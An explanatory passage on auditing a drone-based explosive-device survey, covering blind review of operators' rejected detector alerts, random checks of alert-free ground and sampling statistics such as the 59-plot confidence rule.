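Test images show how operators handle the devices the testers thought of. To learn how they handle other devices, the team needs records from real flights. For each rejected alert, the team can save the clip, the detector's score, the time the operator spent and the reason for the rejection. A second person, who doesn't know the operator's decision, then reviews a sample.

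Reviewing a purely random sample of rejected alerts would find few wrongly rejected devices. If the operator wrongly rejects 10% of the correct alerts and rightly rejects 90% of the false ones, each search in the 10,000-object example leaves about 90 rejected alerts, and these include a real device in about half of searches. Reviewing a random tenth of them would find a wrongly rejected device about once in 22 searches. Reviewing all the high-scoring rejections, plus a small random sample of the rest, should find more of these devices for the same effort.

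To find devices that both the detector and the operator missed, trained clearance staff have to check some ground that had no alerts, using equipment that can also find buried objects. They should choose the plots at random, because a team that checks only suspicious places will learn little about the rest. The 59-device calculation works here too. If 59 randomly chosen plots contain no devices, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the plots contain one. Among 1,000 plots, that could still mean nearly 50 with devices.

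Humanitarian teams can get some of this evidence with little extra work, because clearance staff eventually search many of the fields that drones have surveyed. Each time they find a device, someone can check the drone images to see whether it was visible, whether the detector marked it and what the operator decided. These fields were already suspected of containing devices, so the miss rate may not apply to land that the survey judged clear.
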